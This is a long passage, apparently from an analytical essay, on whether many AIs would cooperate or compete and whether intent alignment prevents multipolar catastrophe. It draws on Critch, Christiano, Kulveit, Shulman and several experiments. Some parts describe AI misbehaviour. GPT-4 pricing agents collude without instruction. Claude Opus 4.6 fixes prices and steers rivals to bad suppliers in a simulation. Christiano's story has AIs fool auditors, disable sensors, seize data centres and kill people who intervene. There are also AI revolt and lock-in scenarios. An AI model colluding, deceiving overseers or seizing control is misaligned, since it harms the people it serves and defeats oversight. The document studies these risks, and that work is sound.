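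Binding agreements would prevent the disaster if they had the right terms. If 99 of the AIs promised not to seize, the last could still gain 0.1 by refusing to join them. An agreement that took effect only when all 100 had signed would give each AI a choice between 90 and 1. A penalty would also work. Since seizing is worth only 0.1 to an AI, a guaranteed fine of slightly more than 1 of the 10 units of resources it took would deter it. The main difficulty would be finding someone who can detect every seizure and collect the fine.

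The same failure can protect people from AIs with bad goals. Suppose 100 AIs could revolt, and each one that joins loses 1 unit of utility but raises every AI's utility, including its own, by 0.5. An AI that joins loses 0.5 on balance, so none joins, even though each would be 49 better off if they all did. Better cooperation between AIs would prevent the first disaster but cause the revolt, so whether it helps people depends on the AIs' goals.

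### Deals between parties who disagree about the facts

Even an efficient group may not have fixed priorities. Critch shows why with the example of Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green.

If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each of them gets 20. They would both prefer a bet in which Alice gets the whole cake if it looks red and Bob gets it if it looks green, because each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. No robot with fixed weights would carry out that bet. If Alice's weight is below 1/3, the robot gives Bob the whole cake whatever its colour. If her weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot cuts the cake in half. If her weight is above 2/3, the robot gives her the whole cake.

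An efficient policy instead multiplies each party's weight by the probability that the party had given to what the robot then sees. Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 1/2 each and the cake looks red:

Alice: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45

Bob: 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05

The weights are now in the ratio 9 to 1, so the robot gives Alice the cake. If a second observation favoured her just as strongly, she would have almost 99% of the total weight. Over time, the robot gives more and more weight to whoever predicts best. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), a later version of the paper, confirms that the weights stay constant if the parties have the same beliefs.

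The group can still be described as one maximiser, though a strange one that acts as if a hidden coin toss had determined both how the world works and whose utility matters. Either Alice is right about the world and her goals count, or Bob is right and his goals count. An observer who didn't know about the bet might think the robot's values had changed.

The analysis assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Alice suspected that Bob had seen something she hadn't, she might change her mind or offer him more influence in return for the information. Each also has a reason to misreport their beliefs to get better terms.

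### Committees, markets and contracts

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that a group can avoid being exploited without having a utility function of its own. His example is a committee that changes its pizza order only if every member agrees. One member wants pepperoni and another wants mushrooms, so the committee keeps whichever it has. Nobody can charge the committee for a series of trades that ends with the pizza it started with, because each trade would have to suit both members.

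Wentworth argued that financial markets are similar. A market's choices depend on how wealth is divided among its traders, which depends on past events. Two markets with identical prices today may respond differently to the same offer because different traders have grown rich in each. Traders will not give their wealth to one another, so the market has no preference between one division and another.

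Four years later, Wentworth changed his mind. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) credits Soares with the objection that the earlier argument allowed the members to trade but not to sign contracts. In the new example, David and John share a pizza, and each can veto a change of topping. These are their utilities:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

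John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. They can therefore get stuck with mushroom or anchovy, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. They could do better by agreeing in advance that each will sometimes give up his veto.

For instance, suppose the vetoes leave them with mushroom 50% of the time, anchovy 30% and pepperoni 20%. The contract shifts 10 percentage points from mushroom to anchovy and 10 from anchovy to pepperoni, so mushroom falls to 40%, anchovy stays at 30% and pepperoni rises to 30%. David's expected utility rises from 1.8 to 1.9 and John's from 1.9 to 2.0. They can keep making such contracts until none would help them both, at which point the pair's choices fit a single utility function.

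The reply acknowledges that bargaining could break down and that the argument may need bets or insurance if the members have different beliefs. Enforcement may be a bigger obstacle. Both parties may favour a lottery beforehand, but the loser can have a strong reason to back out afterwards. AIs that had already handed their resources to a jointly built successor could not back out, but traders in an ordinary market often can. The members might not need a contract if they could foresee later trades. For example, John could accept anchovy because he knew that an offer of pepperoni would follow and that David would allow it.

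*Why Not Subagents?* also challenges economists who think that real markets do not act like a single maximiser. If members of a group are missing out on contracts that would benefit them all, somebody could make money by arranging those contracts. Many such opportunities seem to remain, which suggests that contracts are expensive to design and enforce. AI could make them much cheaper, and groups would then behave more like single maximisers.

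### Group agents and who belongs to them

A group's decision rules can also make it act as one agent, even if its members never merge their goals. Tomašev and colleagues draw on the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit for their view that a group may have motives its members lack. Suppose three AIs run a company that will launch a product only if it is both safe and profitable.

| | Safe? | Profitable? | Launch? |
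|---|---|---|---|
| First AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second AI | Yes | No | No |
| Third AI | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Of the company's three AIs, most think the product is safe, most think it is profitable, and most think the company should not launch it. The company needs a rule for turning these votes into a consistent decision. If the AIs vote only on safety and profit, the company launches a product that two of the three would have held back. Anyone predicting the company's behaviour would have to know the rule as well as what each AI wants.

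Tomašev and colleagues contrast group agents of this kind with markets, where prices coordinate many separate decisions and nobody decides for the whole. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists large collectives of agents as one of four possible routes to superintelligence. Such a collective could be organised as a firm or as a market, so we could not tell from its abilities alone whether it had one goal.

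Bargaining and voting both need a settled list of participants. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, points out that AIs may copy themselves, merge or split, and that somebody then has to decide which of them count as the same agent. If two AIs agree to give every AI equal weight and one then makes nine copies of itself, it and its copies hold ten of the eleven weights, or about 91%. A stable deal would have to settle the weights before anyone made copies.

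Perrier also considers AIs whose preferences change with context, so that no single ranking fits all their choices. A group of such AIs would have no stable utilities to add up.

### Pricing experiments

Collusion between sellers gives economists a way to measure how closely a group resembles one maximiser. They compare the sellers' profit with what they would earn under full competition and under a monopoly:

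profit gain = (actual − competitive) / (monopoly − competitive).

The value is 0 if the sellers compete fully and 1 if they earn as much as a single owner would by setting every price to maximise total profit.

Emilio Calvano and colleagues used this measure in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They had simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Each program learned by trial and error from its own profits and could not communicate with the others. Two sellers typically reached a profit gain of 70% to 90%. In the main version of the experiment, the average gain was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four. The programs also learned to punish price cuts. When the researchers forced one to cut its price, its rival cut its own, and then both gradually returned to high prices.

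These programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, which made the result seem remote from real markets. Language models need far fewer. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had pairs of agents based on GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds. Nobody told the agents to collude, but they soon charged more than the competitive price. Small changes to the instructions affected prices considerably. Agents charged less when the instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, but still more than the competitive price.

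In a 2026 simulation by Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents, several models ran competing vending machines and could negotiate openly. They were told to make as much money as possible. Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its three competitors to fix prices, including $2.50 for standard items. It also directed competitors to expensive suppliers and sold chocolate bars at a 75% markup to one that had run out of stock. The four agents cooperated on prices but exploited one another in other dealings, so even a successful cartel may act like one maximiser in only some of its activities.

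### Cooperation experiments

Agents that collude on prices can still fail to look after a shared resource. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Giorgio Piatti and colleagues put five agents in charge of a simulated lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month the agents fish and can discuss their plans, and then the remaining fish double, up to the limit. If each agent takes 10 tonnes, the 50 tonnes left grow back to 100, so they can repeat this forever. If each takes 15, the 25 tonnes left grow back to only 50, and the same catch the next month would empty the lake.

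The researchers ran this and two similar games with 15 language models. Even the best model kept the resource going for the full 12 months in fewer than 54% of runs. The agents did much better when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

Greater reasoning ability does not necessarily make models more cooperative. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado gave each model in a group of four 100 points, which it could keep or put into a pool that the experimenters would double and share equally. A contribution of 100 returns only 50 to the giver, so keeping the points is better for each model but worse for the group. GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time, while OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem before it answers, contributed 20%.

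*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), by David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, tested how well language models cooperate when they can enforce good behaviour. Agents chose between a group whose members could pay to punish or reward one another and a group without such powers. Some conventional language models kept cooperation high, but the o1 models struggled to do so.

These results fit the 100-AI game better than they fit the view that AIs naturally act as one. But they come from models now well behind the best ones, and paying to punish someone is a much weaker tool than an unbreakable contract. The results are poor evidence about AIs that could inspect one another or build a joint successor.

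### Copies of one model

In their discussion of the rule of law, Yudkowsky and Soares count many instances as one AI if they all work toward the same end, but copies of a model do not always do so. The 100 AIs in the game could be exact copies running the same formula, but R would stand for a different stock of resources in each case. Likewise, two copies of a model that work for competing shops may both try to maximise "my client's profit" and so have opposing goals. If the copies in the game all cared only about H, their utility functions would be the same, and they would have nothing to bargain over.

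Copies may also find it easier to cooperate because they tend to make the same choice in the same situation. A copy in the 100-AI game might reason that if it seizes resources, the others probably will too. It gains 0.1 by seizing and loses 0.9 for each additional AI that does the same. By this reasoning, it should hold back if it expects even 0.12 more seizures, on average, among the other 99 when it seizes than when it holds back. Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is sound when one choice does not cause the others. If AIs reason this way, they could cooperate without a contract.

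So far, copies of the same model have not reliably cooperated, and whether they did has depended on the model. The five agents that shared each lake in Piatti and colleagues' experiment were instances of the same model. Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes also built each population from a single model in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024). Their agents could give away resources, which doubled in value for the recipient. Over several generations, populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more generous, while populations of GPT-4o did not.

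In *The AI in the Mirror*, Olivia Long and Carter Teplica (2025) had models play a game in which players repeatedly contribute to a shared pool. Telling a model that it was playing against itself raised its contributions under some instructions and lowered them under others.

The software engineer Sean Goedecke likewise concludes that current language models do not cooperate by default or treat another instance's task as partly their own. He argues that AI agents will get caught in competitive traps whether they have interests of their own or just follow their users' instructions. He thinks they would avoid these traps only if there were a single super-powerful agent or if all copies of a model saw themselves as the same individual.

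## If every AI serves its owner, can the whole still fail?

Goedecke claims that AI agents will get caught in competitive traps even if they only follow instructions. Critch defended a similar claim in 2021. In the comments under Critch's post on the Production Web, several researchers replied that the disaster could hardly happen unless individual AIs were already failing the people they worked for. If they are right, intent alignment would prevent most of the harm in Critch's stories, and a world of many AIs would need much the same technical solution as a world with one.

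### The missing shareholders

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objected that the automated companies in the story are misaligned in the ordinary sense, because they do not serve their owners. Critch had described each company as roughly maximising production, and Christiano made the same point as Kosoy by asking why a company that served its shareholders would do that. He argued that if food and oxygen ran short, a chief-executive AI that cared about what the shareholders wanted would work as hard to secure them as it had to secure materials for its factories.

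Christiano did not think competition explained the difference. An aligned company would also automate fully, join the network of trades and produce as efficiently as it could. Competitive pressure explains why companies produce and save so much, but not why the proceeds never reach the owners. He also asked why the AI would not tell the board where events were heading, since the outcome is catastrophic for the machines' plans as well as for people.

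Critch answered by describing how a board might lose control. At first the AI meets the directors regularly and they correct its decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the AI to act without them. The AI warns that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, and they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but the boards fail to agree, and antitrust law may make agreement harder. The company serves its owners less and less, even though the AI has followed its instructions throughout.

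Christiano considers this AI plainly misaligned. It keeps its owners happy with each decision while drifting away from what they really want, which is a standard example of what alignment research is meant to prevent. An aligned AI could work unsupervised for a year and still hand over the profits when the board asked for them.

Another commenter suggested that Critch and Christiano disagreed about how much work the meetings would take. If one team could correct the AI in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned to begin with, as Critch assumed. If correcting it took a large share of the effort that had gone into training it, Christiano's description would fit better.

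### Alignment as a matter of degree

Critch thought that Christiano was treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks. Critch preferred to treat it as a quantity, and used some arithmetic to show why "almost perfect" can be far from perfect:

1^1,000,000 = 1, but 0.9999^1,000,000 ≈ 4 × 10^−44.

If each of a million decisions preserved 99.99% of a company's alignment with its owners, and nobody repaired the losses, almost no alignment would be left at the end. If each board meeting restored alignment completely, a meeting after every 100 decisions would keep it above 99%. With a meeting after every 10,000, it would fall to about 37% before each one. So even on Critch's view, the result depends on how often and how well someone corrects the AI.

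Christiano was willing to discuss degrees of alignment, but he did not accept that the AIs in the story were close to aligned, because they behaved well only when their owners could check and knew that their other actions would lead to their owners' deaths.

Critch then offered a version in which the technology does serve its owners. Two cultures, A and B, both want to preserve human values. Within A, a business subculture emerges that cares more about efficiency, and the change is too subtle to prompt the leaders of A and B to meet and stop it. The subculture makes A more productive, so B allows a similar one to grow to keep up. The AIs do what the members of these subcultures want, but the members care less and less about human survival.

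This answers the objection about misaligned AIs but raises the question of why the subcultures would win. Christiano pointed out that people who care about human flourishing can also invest their money to gain influence. Critch replied that groups with simple, shared values might cooperate better than whole cultures can. Christiano responded with the example of an American widget maker that freely gave its production methods to Chinese competitors. It would lose business to one that charged for them, so competition would select against the cooperation that Critch's argument needs. Critch answered that two monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both gained. That is true, but companies that serve their shareholders could make the same agreement, and Critch did not show why the least humane parts of an economy would be the best at making deals.

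### Christiano's version of the story

Critch's post prompted Christiano to publish a story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. In it, AI runs factories, investment funds and weapons programmes during a boom that people can't follow in detail, so they judge the systems by results. The early failures are easy to see. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report nonexistent revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as reports from it look good.

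Developers respond by penalising results later found to be fraudulent, and they add cameras, satellites and further audits. This works for a long time, but it also trains the machines to ensure that nobody ever reports a problem. Eventually the machines disable the sensors, seize the data centres, replace the training data with reports that everything is perfect, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

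Christiano did not present this story as a forecast. He assumed that alignment was somewhat harder, society handled AI more competently, and the outcome was worse than he expected. He put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count.

Critch asked which machines in the story were misaligned, and Christiano answered that all of them were. Each looks for plans that people will judge to be good in hindsight, and none is a machine that tries to help people but fails because of the others. The watchdogs, for example, alarm or reassure people according to what people ask for, whereas an aligned watchdog would explain how the sensors might become corrupted and suggest how to prevent it.

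One commenter thought Critch's approach made most sense if people could live with slightly misaligned AIs by monitoring them constantly and easing competition between companies. Christiano's story is a warning about that plan, because people in it do monitor the AIs, and the failure comes after the monitoring has become too complicated for them to check.

In a newsletter summary of the two stories, Shah observed that Critch's emphasised a failure of coordination and Christiano's a failure of intent alignment. He thought that both failures made each story more plausible, and that eliminating or greatly reducing either one would make the story implausible. Critch agreed.

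To illustrate Shah's view, suppose there is a 40% chance that developers fail to align their AIs and, if they fail, a 50% chance that companies and governments fail to agree to hold back. The chance of both failures is 20%, and halving either number reduces it to 10%. The agreement between Shah and Critch covers only stories that involve both failures. Christiano thinks AI also creates or worsens many existential risks that intent alignment would not remove.

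### Honest advisers for a few powerful leaders

Carl Shulman made an earlier version of Davidson's argument about truthful advisers. He argued that a few governments have enough power to stop disasters like those in Critch's stories. By his 2021 figures, the American economy produced more than $20 trillion a year and the Chinese economy more than $14 trillion, and AI and computing were even more concentrated. Such governments regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction.

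If their AI advisers did not lie about an approaching catastrophe, leaders would learn that they were going to die along with everyone else. They could then agree to force companies to slow down, and could make large sacrifices to do so while still staying ahead of smaller rivals. Shulman compared the task to avoiding nuclear war, which gives leaders a stronger personal motive than limiting climate change does. Within each country, AI advisers could also help officials detect and suppress an AI company's attempt to overthrow the government.

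Shulman acknowledged that this could fail if AI let small companies or countries match the great powers before anyone could stop them. Leaders might also knowingly take enormous risks despite good advice, though he thought they probably would not. An honest warning can be easy to ignore if the risk in any one year is small. If an adviser correctly reports a 2% annual chance of a catastrophic war and leaders accept it every year, the chance of at least one such war in 40 years is

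1 − 0.98^40 ≈ 55%.

Another commenter described a version of Critch's Flash War in which even the advisers see no danger. Military leaders delegate decisions to AIs that they wrongly believe to be extremely competent. Each AI tries to serve its own side throughout, and expects its threats of automatic retaliation to keep the peace. Once war breaks out, leaders may still think their best chance is to keep relying on the AIs.

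Shulman doubted that leaders would completely and irreversibly delegate to systems so bad at predicting the result. An AI capable enough to run a nuclear force should be reasonably good at forecasting a war. The commenter replied that leaders might see an AI perform well in other fields and assume it was equally good at forecasting war, particularly if they were rushing to deploy it. Governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before.

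The honest-adviser argument is incomplete, as this reply shows, because a well-meaning adviser can be wrong. The argument holds only if advisers also forecast rare events well and leaders can tell whether they do. The commenter added that if leaders could judge their systems correctly, that might be because researchers had already studied how AIs behave in conflicts.

Critch asked Shulman how confident he was that the United States and China would avoid a race to the bottom. Critch himself gave at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control over their technology this century until humanity died out against its will. He gave a unipolar takeover at most about 3%. He had lowered both figures significantly over the previous three years or so, because computer scientists were discussing the risks more openly and governments were putting pressure on technology companies.

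These personal judgements don't measure how much danger would remain after developers solved intent alignment. Shulman pointed out that a rebellion by misaligned AIs could easily involve software from several companies or countries. Such a disaster would be multipolar, but aligning those AIs would prevent it.

### What each side would predict

The two sides' arguments imply different predictions about what would happen if developers solved intent alignment tomorrow and aligned AIs cost little extra, which suggests that the dispute is not just about words.

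| | Christiano, Kosoy and Shulman | Critch |
|---|---|---|
| A board asks its AI where the company is heading | The AI gives an honest warning, and the board can act on it | The board may hear the warning but carry on because its rivals do |
| Automated companies grow rich | Shareholders decide how to use the profits | Boards give up control, and human needs gradually lose out to production |
| The great powers face a shared danger | Advisers help the few leaders involved to reach a deal | The change may be too subtle to prompt negotiations |
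| AIs with different owners need to cooperate | Owners can ask their AIs to work out how | Alignment does not make the AIs good at bargaining |

Part of the disagreement over chief-executive AIs was about terminology. Critch would have called such an AI "imperfectly aligned" but was willing to call it misaligned. Researchers could still test the predictions in the table by observing whether boards with trustworthy AIs gave up control anyway, and whether those AIs could negotiate agreements that their owners had failed to reach.

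Kosoy agreed that AIs serving different owners could produce a result that was bad for all of them, as with the hundred well-meaning AIs that each seize a few resources. But Kosoy argued that people with aligned AIs could ask them to design more cooperative ones, and that an uncooperative AI would have reason to change itself if it saw even a small chance that others would do the same. Kosoy thought this made it plausible that solving alignment would also solve the problem of cooperation, but wanted more research.

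The burden of proof seems fairly divided. Critch's critics have shown that the Production Web needs an explanation of why people stop benefiting from machines they own, but they still have to show that aligned AIs could make deals in time.

### Which owners would the AIs serve?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised the same objection after Kulveit and colleagues published their argument in 2025. He cited Christiano's and Kosoy's replies to Critch and doubted that gradual disempowerment could happen if aligning an AI with its user took almost no extra resources. Like Davidson, he expected people in power to ask their AIs for advice and act on the warnings.

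In a comment on Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit wrote that much depends on what "aligned" means. An AI could do what its developer wants, and resolve conflicts between those wants tolerably well, without preventing gradual disempowerment. Kulveit agreed that the argument would fail if "aligned" meant something much stronger, such as doing what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection.

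Kulveit also expects companies and states to have AIs that serve the institution rather than the people nominally in charge. If the American government's AIs served the state in general, officials might end up approving decisions they no longer controlled. If the AIs served the president personally, the country would become a dictatorship, which citizens and other parts of the state would resist.

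Kulveit gives Britain's tax office as an example of empty formal power. It still collects revenue in the king's name, but he no longer has much say over how the government spends it. Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly and gradually. Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France were executed, and later British kings gave up power partly because they knew what might happen if they refused. The example shows that titles can outlast power, but the history looks more like a takeover than a gradual loss.

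Kulveit's *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* (2025) considers a world in which each person has an AI that serves only them. Kulveit thinks this would help but would not be enough. At present, someone who sues a large company faces human lawyers and can sometimes outwit them. If both sides use AI, the company can pay for a far more capable system. Its AIs can also share information and pursue one strategy, while the AIs of millions of individuals have different goals and must first agree on what to do. Kulveit concludes that people would still need something like a state committed to giving its citizens power.

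This is a good reason to expect most people to lose ground, but companies also have owners. One commenter raised Christiano's question again by asking why a company would do something catastrophic for its own shareholders.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) gives a smaller example of an AI that serves one person at others' expense. A manager's scheduling assistant might keep reserving the few meeting rooms, leaving colleagues unable to organise their own work. The paper's experiments show that an assistant can reduce a bystander's power without malicious intent. Even in the same surroundings, the size of the reduction depends heavily on the assistant's objective, and more capable assistants do not always cause a larger one. The manager still gains in this example. For the whole group to fail, many assistants would have to interfere with one another until even their own users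 were worse off.

An owner's intentions can also be harmful in themselves. *Misalignment or misuse?* points out that a fully aligned AGI would pursue bad outcomes if the people it served had thoughtless or malicious goals. If a small group had a near-monopoly on such systems, everyone else could lose control of the future even if every AI did what its owners intended.

### The cost of keeping people in charge

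One defender of the gradual account described a contest between two teams of people and AIs. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B gives its AI the same instruction but adds that the team's people must stay in charge. The defender expected that if the more powerful team always wins, Team A will survive, but its people will no longer be in control.

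Greenblatt replied that aligned AIs would make B's condition almost free. B's AI could pursue power just as A's does and leave people to decide how to use it in the end. He then put numbers on a version with two companies, in which B's lead over A is equally likely to be anything from −3 to +3 months and the company that is ahead takes everything. If B spends d months on safety work that succeeds with probability q, then

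chance that B wins with people in charge = (3 − d)/6 × q.

If alignment is already solved, d is 0 and q is 1, so the chance is 50%. If B needs a month for safety work that is only 50% likely to succeed, the chance falls to 2/6 × 1/2, or about 17%. Competition does a lot of damage in the second case, but only because B has not already aligned its AIs. Greenblatt therefore regards this as an ordinary alignment failure made worse by a race. He thought the disagreement came down to whether alignment would set companies back once or continually.

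The defender's best reply was that owners who have aligned AIs may choose to give up that alignment. Suppose an aligned AI tells its owner that it can build a successor that will win the race but has only a 90% chance of being aligned. The owner agrees, afraid of losing. If this happens seven times, and no later system repairs an earlier failure, the chance that the last system is aligned is 0.9^7, or about 48%. The first AI met Christiano's definition of alignment, since it tried to do what its owner wanted and was honest about the risk, but aligning one generation of AIs does not by itself ensure that the next will be aligned.

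### Would better advice lead to better decisions?

In *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz reviews a paper by Kulveit and colleagues and agrees with its argument that competition will make people lose control even if they solve alignment. One of the paper's co-authors replied in the comments that he was less certain. He thought the important question was whether collective action problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter together.

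He imagined local governments in an arms race, each with its own AGI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race. But they might also compete to be the first to commit to a threat, and the weaker governments might refuse a complicated agreement because they feared it would later leave them without power.

Checking the other side's AI could also be difficult. In one of Davidson's scenarios, country A will sign an agreement only if its AI can inspect the training data and code of country B's AI. Country B refuses because A's AI might pass on B's secrets. Each country would have to trust the other's AI before it could check it.

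People may also reject good advice. Someone replying to Davidson asked why political leaders so often choose bad advisers today, and cited what the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes calls the "conservation of wisdom". If people lack wisdom, an AI that satisfies their preferences won't supply it. Byrnes also questioned Christiano's inference that if the outcome is terrible, the AI must have been misaligned. People's preferences conflict, so an AI could respect someone's wish not to hear unpleasant news and still leave that person much worse off.

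Developers could build AIs that give more weight to what people would want after reflection. Byrnes cautioned that such an AI would be deliberately changing its users' minds, and that people would have less direct control over it. Such an AI is unnecessary when the danger is obvious, so Shulman's argument is strongest for sudden disasters that threaten leaders personally. It is weaker for a loss of influence over decades that leaves each leader comfortable for life.

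People who follow good advice may become less able to notice when it turns bad. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only talk gains control as its user stops second-guessing it, and that its answers influence how quickly this happens. Suppose that 1% of an adviser's recommendations are harmful and that a user catches every harmful one he checks. If he acts on 10% of its recommendations without checking, he follows one harmful recommendation in every 1,000. If years of good advice lead him to act on 90% without checking, he follows nine in every 1,000. The adviser is no worse, and a safety test on the day of release would measure only the first rate.

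## The long run: one victor, a bargain or continuing competition

In their argument about automated companies, Christiano and Critch disagreed partly about how quickly competitive pressure could wear away human values. Christiano thought that if AIs were aligned with their owners, the pressure Critch described would be too weak to do this before the end of time. Critch thought it could happen during the transition to advanced AI. Who is right depends partly on whether and how the competition ends. One power could win and make its goal permanent, several powers could agree to divide the available resources, or competition could continue and keep favouring whatever grows fastest.

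### One goal, locked in

Rulers have always lost control of the future because they died, their heirs disagreed with them, and later readers reinterpreted what they wrote. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* that AGI could remove these obstacles by making it feasible to preserve detailed values, and to run institutions that pursue them, for millions and plausibly trillions of years. They define something as locked in when much of the uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run has disappeared. A locked-in society could therefore keep changing, as long as few long-run outcomes remained possible.

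Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, sets out how a dominant power could lock in a constitution:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It lets the AGI run the country, or builds all police and military AIs to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from building disloyal ones.
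3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places.
4. It reloads the original AGI from time to time to check whether the working versions have drifted. This would be like asking James Madison what the US Constitution means instead of asking the Supreme Court.

Copying protects information very well. If each stored copy of a digit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the majority of three copies is wrong about 3 times in a million, and the majority of five about once in 100 million. But copying would preserve a badly chosen goal just as accurately, so a mistake in the first step could last as long as the institution.

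A group would not need all these tools when it took power. Forethought describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government secures ten years in power, uses them to secure another 20, then uses those to secure another 40. This works only if the risk of losing power falls quickly enough from one period to the next. If the risk is 10% in the first period and halves in each later one, the government has about an 81% chance of lasting forever. If the risk stays at 10% per period, its chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, is 35%.

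The winner could still change its mind. A dictator might give up power, and a constitution could include an amendment procedure. But Forethought expects a dictator to reflect less than other people, because a dictator never has to listen to opposing views. Rebellion would also be unlikely if the regime could design the preferences of each new generation.

Hanson doubts that a world government would stay healthy. *Will World Government Rot?* observes that empires seem to rise and fall consistently, and asks whether today's integrated world differs in a way that would save it. *Dangers of Competent Governance* suggests one cause of decay. Stronger government lets a society function with less competition, which slows the cultural evolution that would otherwise weed out harmful practices. This is a good reason to expect stagnation but a weaker reason to expect collapse, because past empires had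 rivals ready to replace them, while a singleton could decay for a very long time without losing control. However, Hanson's *Beware Competent World Govt* calls a capable world government with bad values the most worrying possibility.

### A division among several powers

War destroys resources, so rivals who understand their situation should usually prefer a deal. Suppose two countries claim the same resources, worth 100 units. Both believe the first has a 60% chance of winning them in a war, which would cost each country 10 units. The first country can expect 50 units from fighting and the second 30, so both gain from any split that gives the first between 50 and 70. The terms depend on the countries' military strength when they negotiate.

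In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi explains why countries may fail to reach or keep such a deal. A country that proved its nuclear forces could survive a surprise attack might also show its enemy how to destroy them. And once the first country controls 60% of the resources, it may be strong enough to demand more.

The two countries could build robots to enforce the agreement, but each would have to trust the software. Assadi describes a 2015 contest in which programmers tried to hide a flaw in code for verifying nuclear disarmament. The winning program appeared to work normally but could accept an object with very little fissile material as a real weapon. Forethought is more hopeful that people will learn to read an AGI's goals from its internal workings. The two countries could then check that all their military AIs would obey the treaty, and the treaty could bind them indefinitely.

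Even a peaceful division might not stay efficient. An economic theorem states that, under certain conditions, markets can sustain any efficient division of resources after a suitable redistribution of wealth. Perrier argues that superintelligent AIs could break those conditions. An AI might manipulate what another party wants, so that party's consent would no longer show that it had benefited. Some rights may have no equivalent in goods or money. And institutions overseeing a far more capable AI may be unable to tell whether it is keeping to the agreement or only appears to be.

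A division could last without a treaty if defending territory were much easier than taking it. Forethought thinks this may be true of star systems, in which case whoever received them first could keep them indefinitely. A "finders keepers" rule would favour the groups most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour the richest. Owners could later trade or give away what they held, but the first allocation would strongly influence the final one. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* therefore suggests delaying large-scale settlement and restricting claims to resources in space.

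### Competition that keeps selecting

Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The spread of farming is a plausible precedent. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but they could feed more people from the same land and so tended to win fights over it. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died out or took up farming. Nobody chose this outcome for humanity or could have organised a worldwide agreement to prevent it.

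Competition could also change what the competitors value. Digital minds that copied themselves might gradually lose any trait that did not help them work or reproduce. Bostrom has suggested an extreme case in which they lose consciousness because it has no economic use. Even if people later stopped the competition, it would already have changed the values they used to choose what came next.

Technology now changes so quickly that selection has little time to favour the practices that suit any one stage of it. Selection would have more time if invention slowed, so the end of technological change could help competition erode the goals of actors in a multipolar world. It could also help a singleton keep its goals.

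Assadi names three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. If such a future is inevitable without any of them, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no defensive advantage, given neither).

With each probability at 50%, the lower bound is 12.5%. For the bound to fall below 1%, someone would have to be more than 99% confident in one of the conditions or about 79% confident in each. The calculation leaves out the chance that humanity dies out or loses power to AI first. It also assumes that values cannot survive open competition, which Christiano disputes.

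### What a lower savings rate costs

Christiano's argument treats competition as a race to invest. Suppose a party's growth rate is proportional to the share of its income that it saves, s, while the average savings rate in the economy is S. If the whole economy grows by a factor of G, the party's wealth grows by a factor of G^(s/S). Its share of the total is therefore multiplied by

G^(s/S) / G = G^(s/S − 1).

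In Christiano's example, the average party saves 99% of its income, one party saves 95%, and the economy grows 10,000 times. He said that this party's share would fall by about half. The formula gives

10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69,

so the party keeps about 69% of its original share. The correction helps his case, since a party would have to save only about 91.5% to lose half its share. But the result depends heavily on the savings rate. The table adds a case of billionfold growth, because the sun gives off more than a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth.

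| Party's savings rate (average 99%) | Share kept after 10,000-fold growth | Share kept after billionfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 91% | 81% |
| 95% | 69% | 43% |
| 90% | 43% | 15% |
| 50% | 1% | 0.004% |

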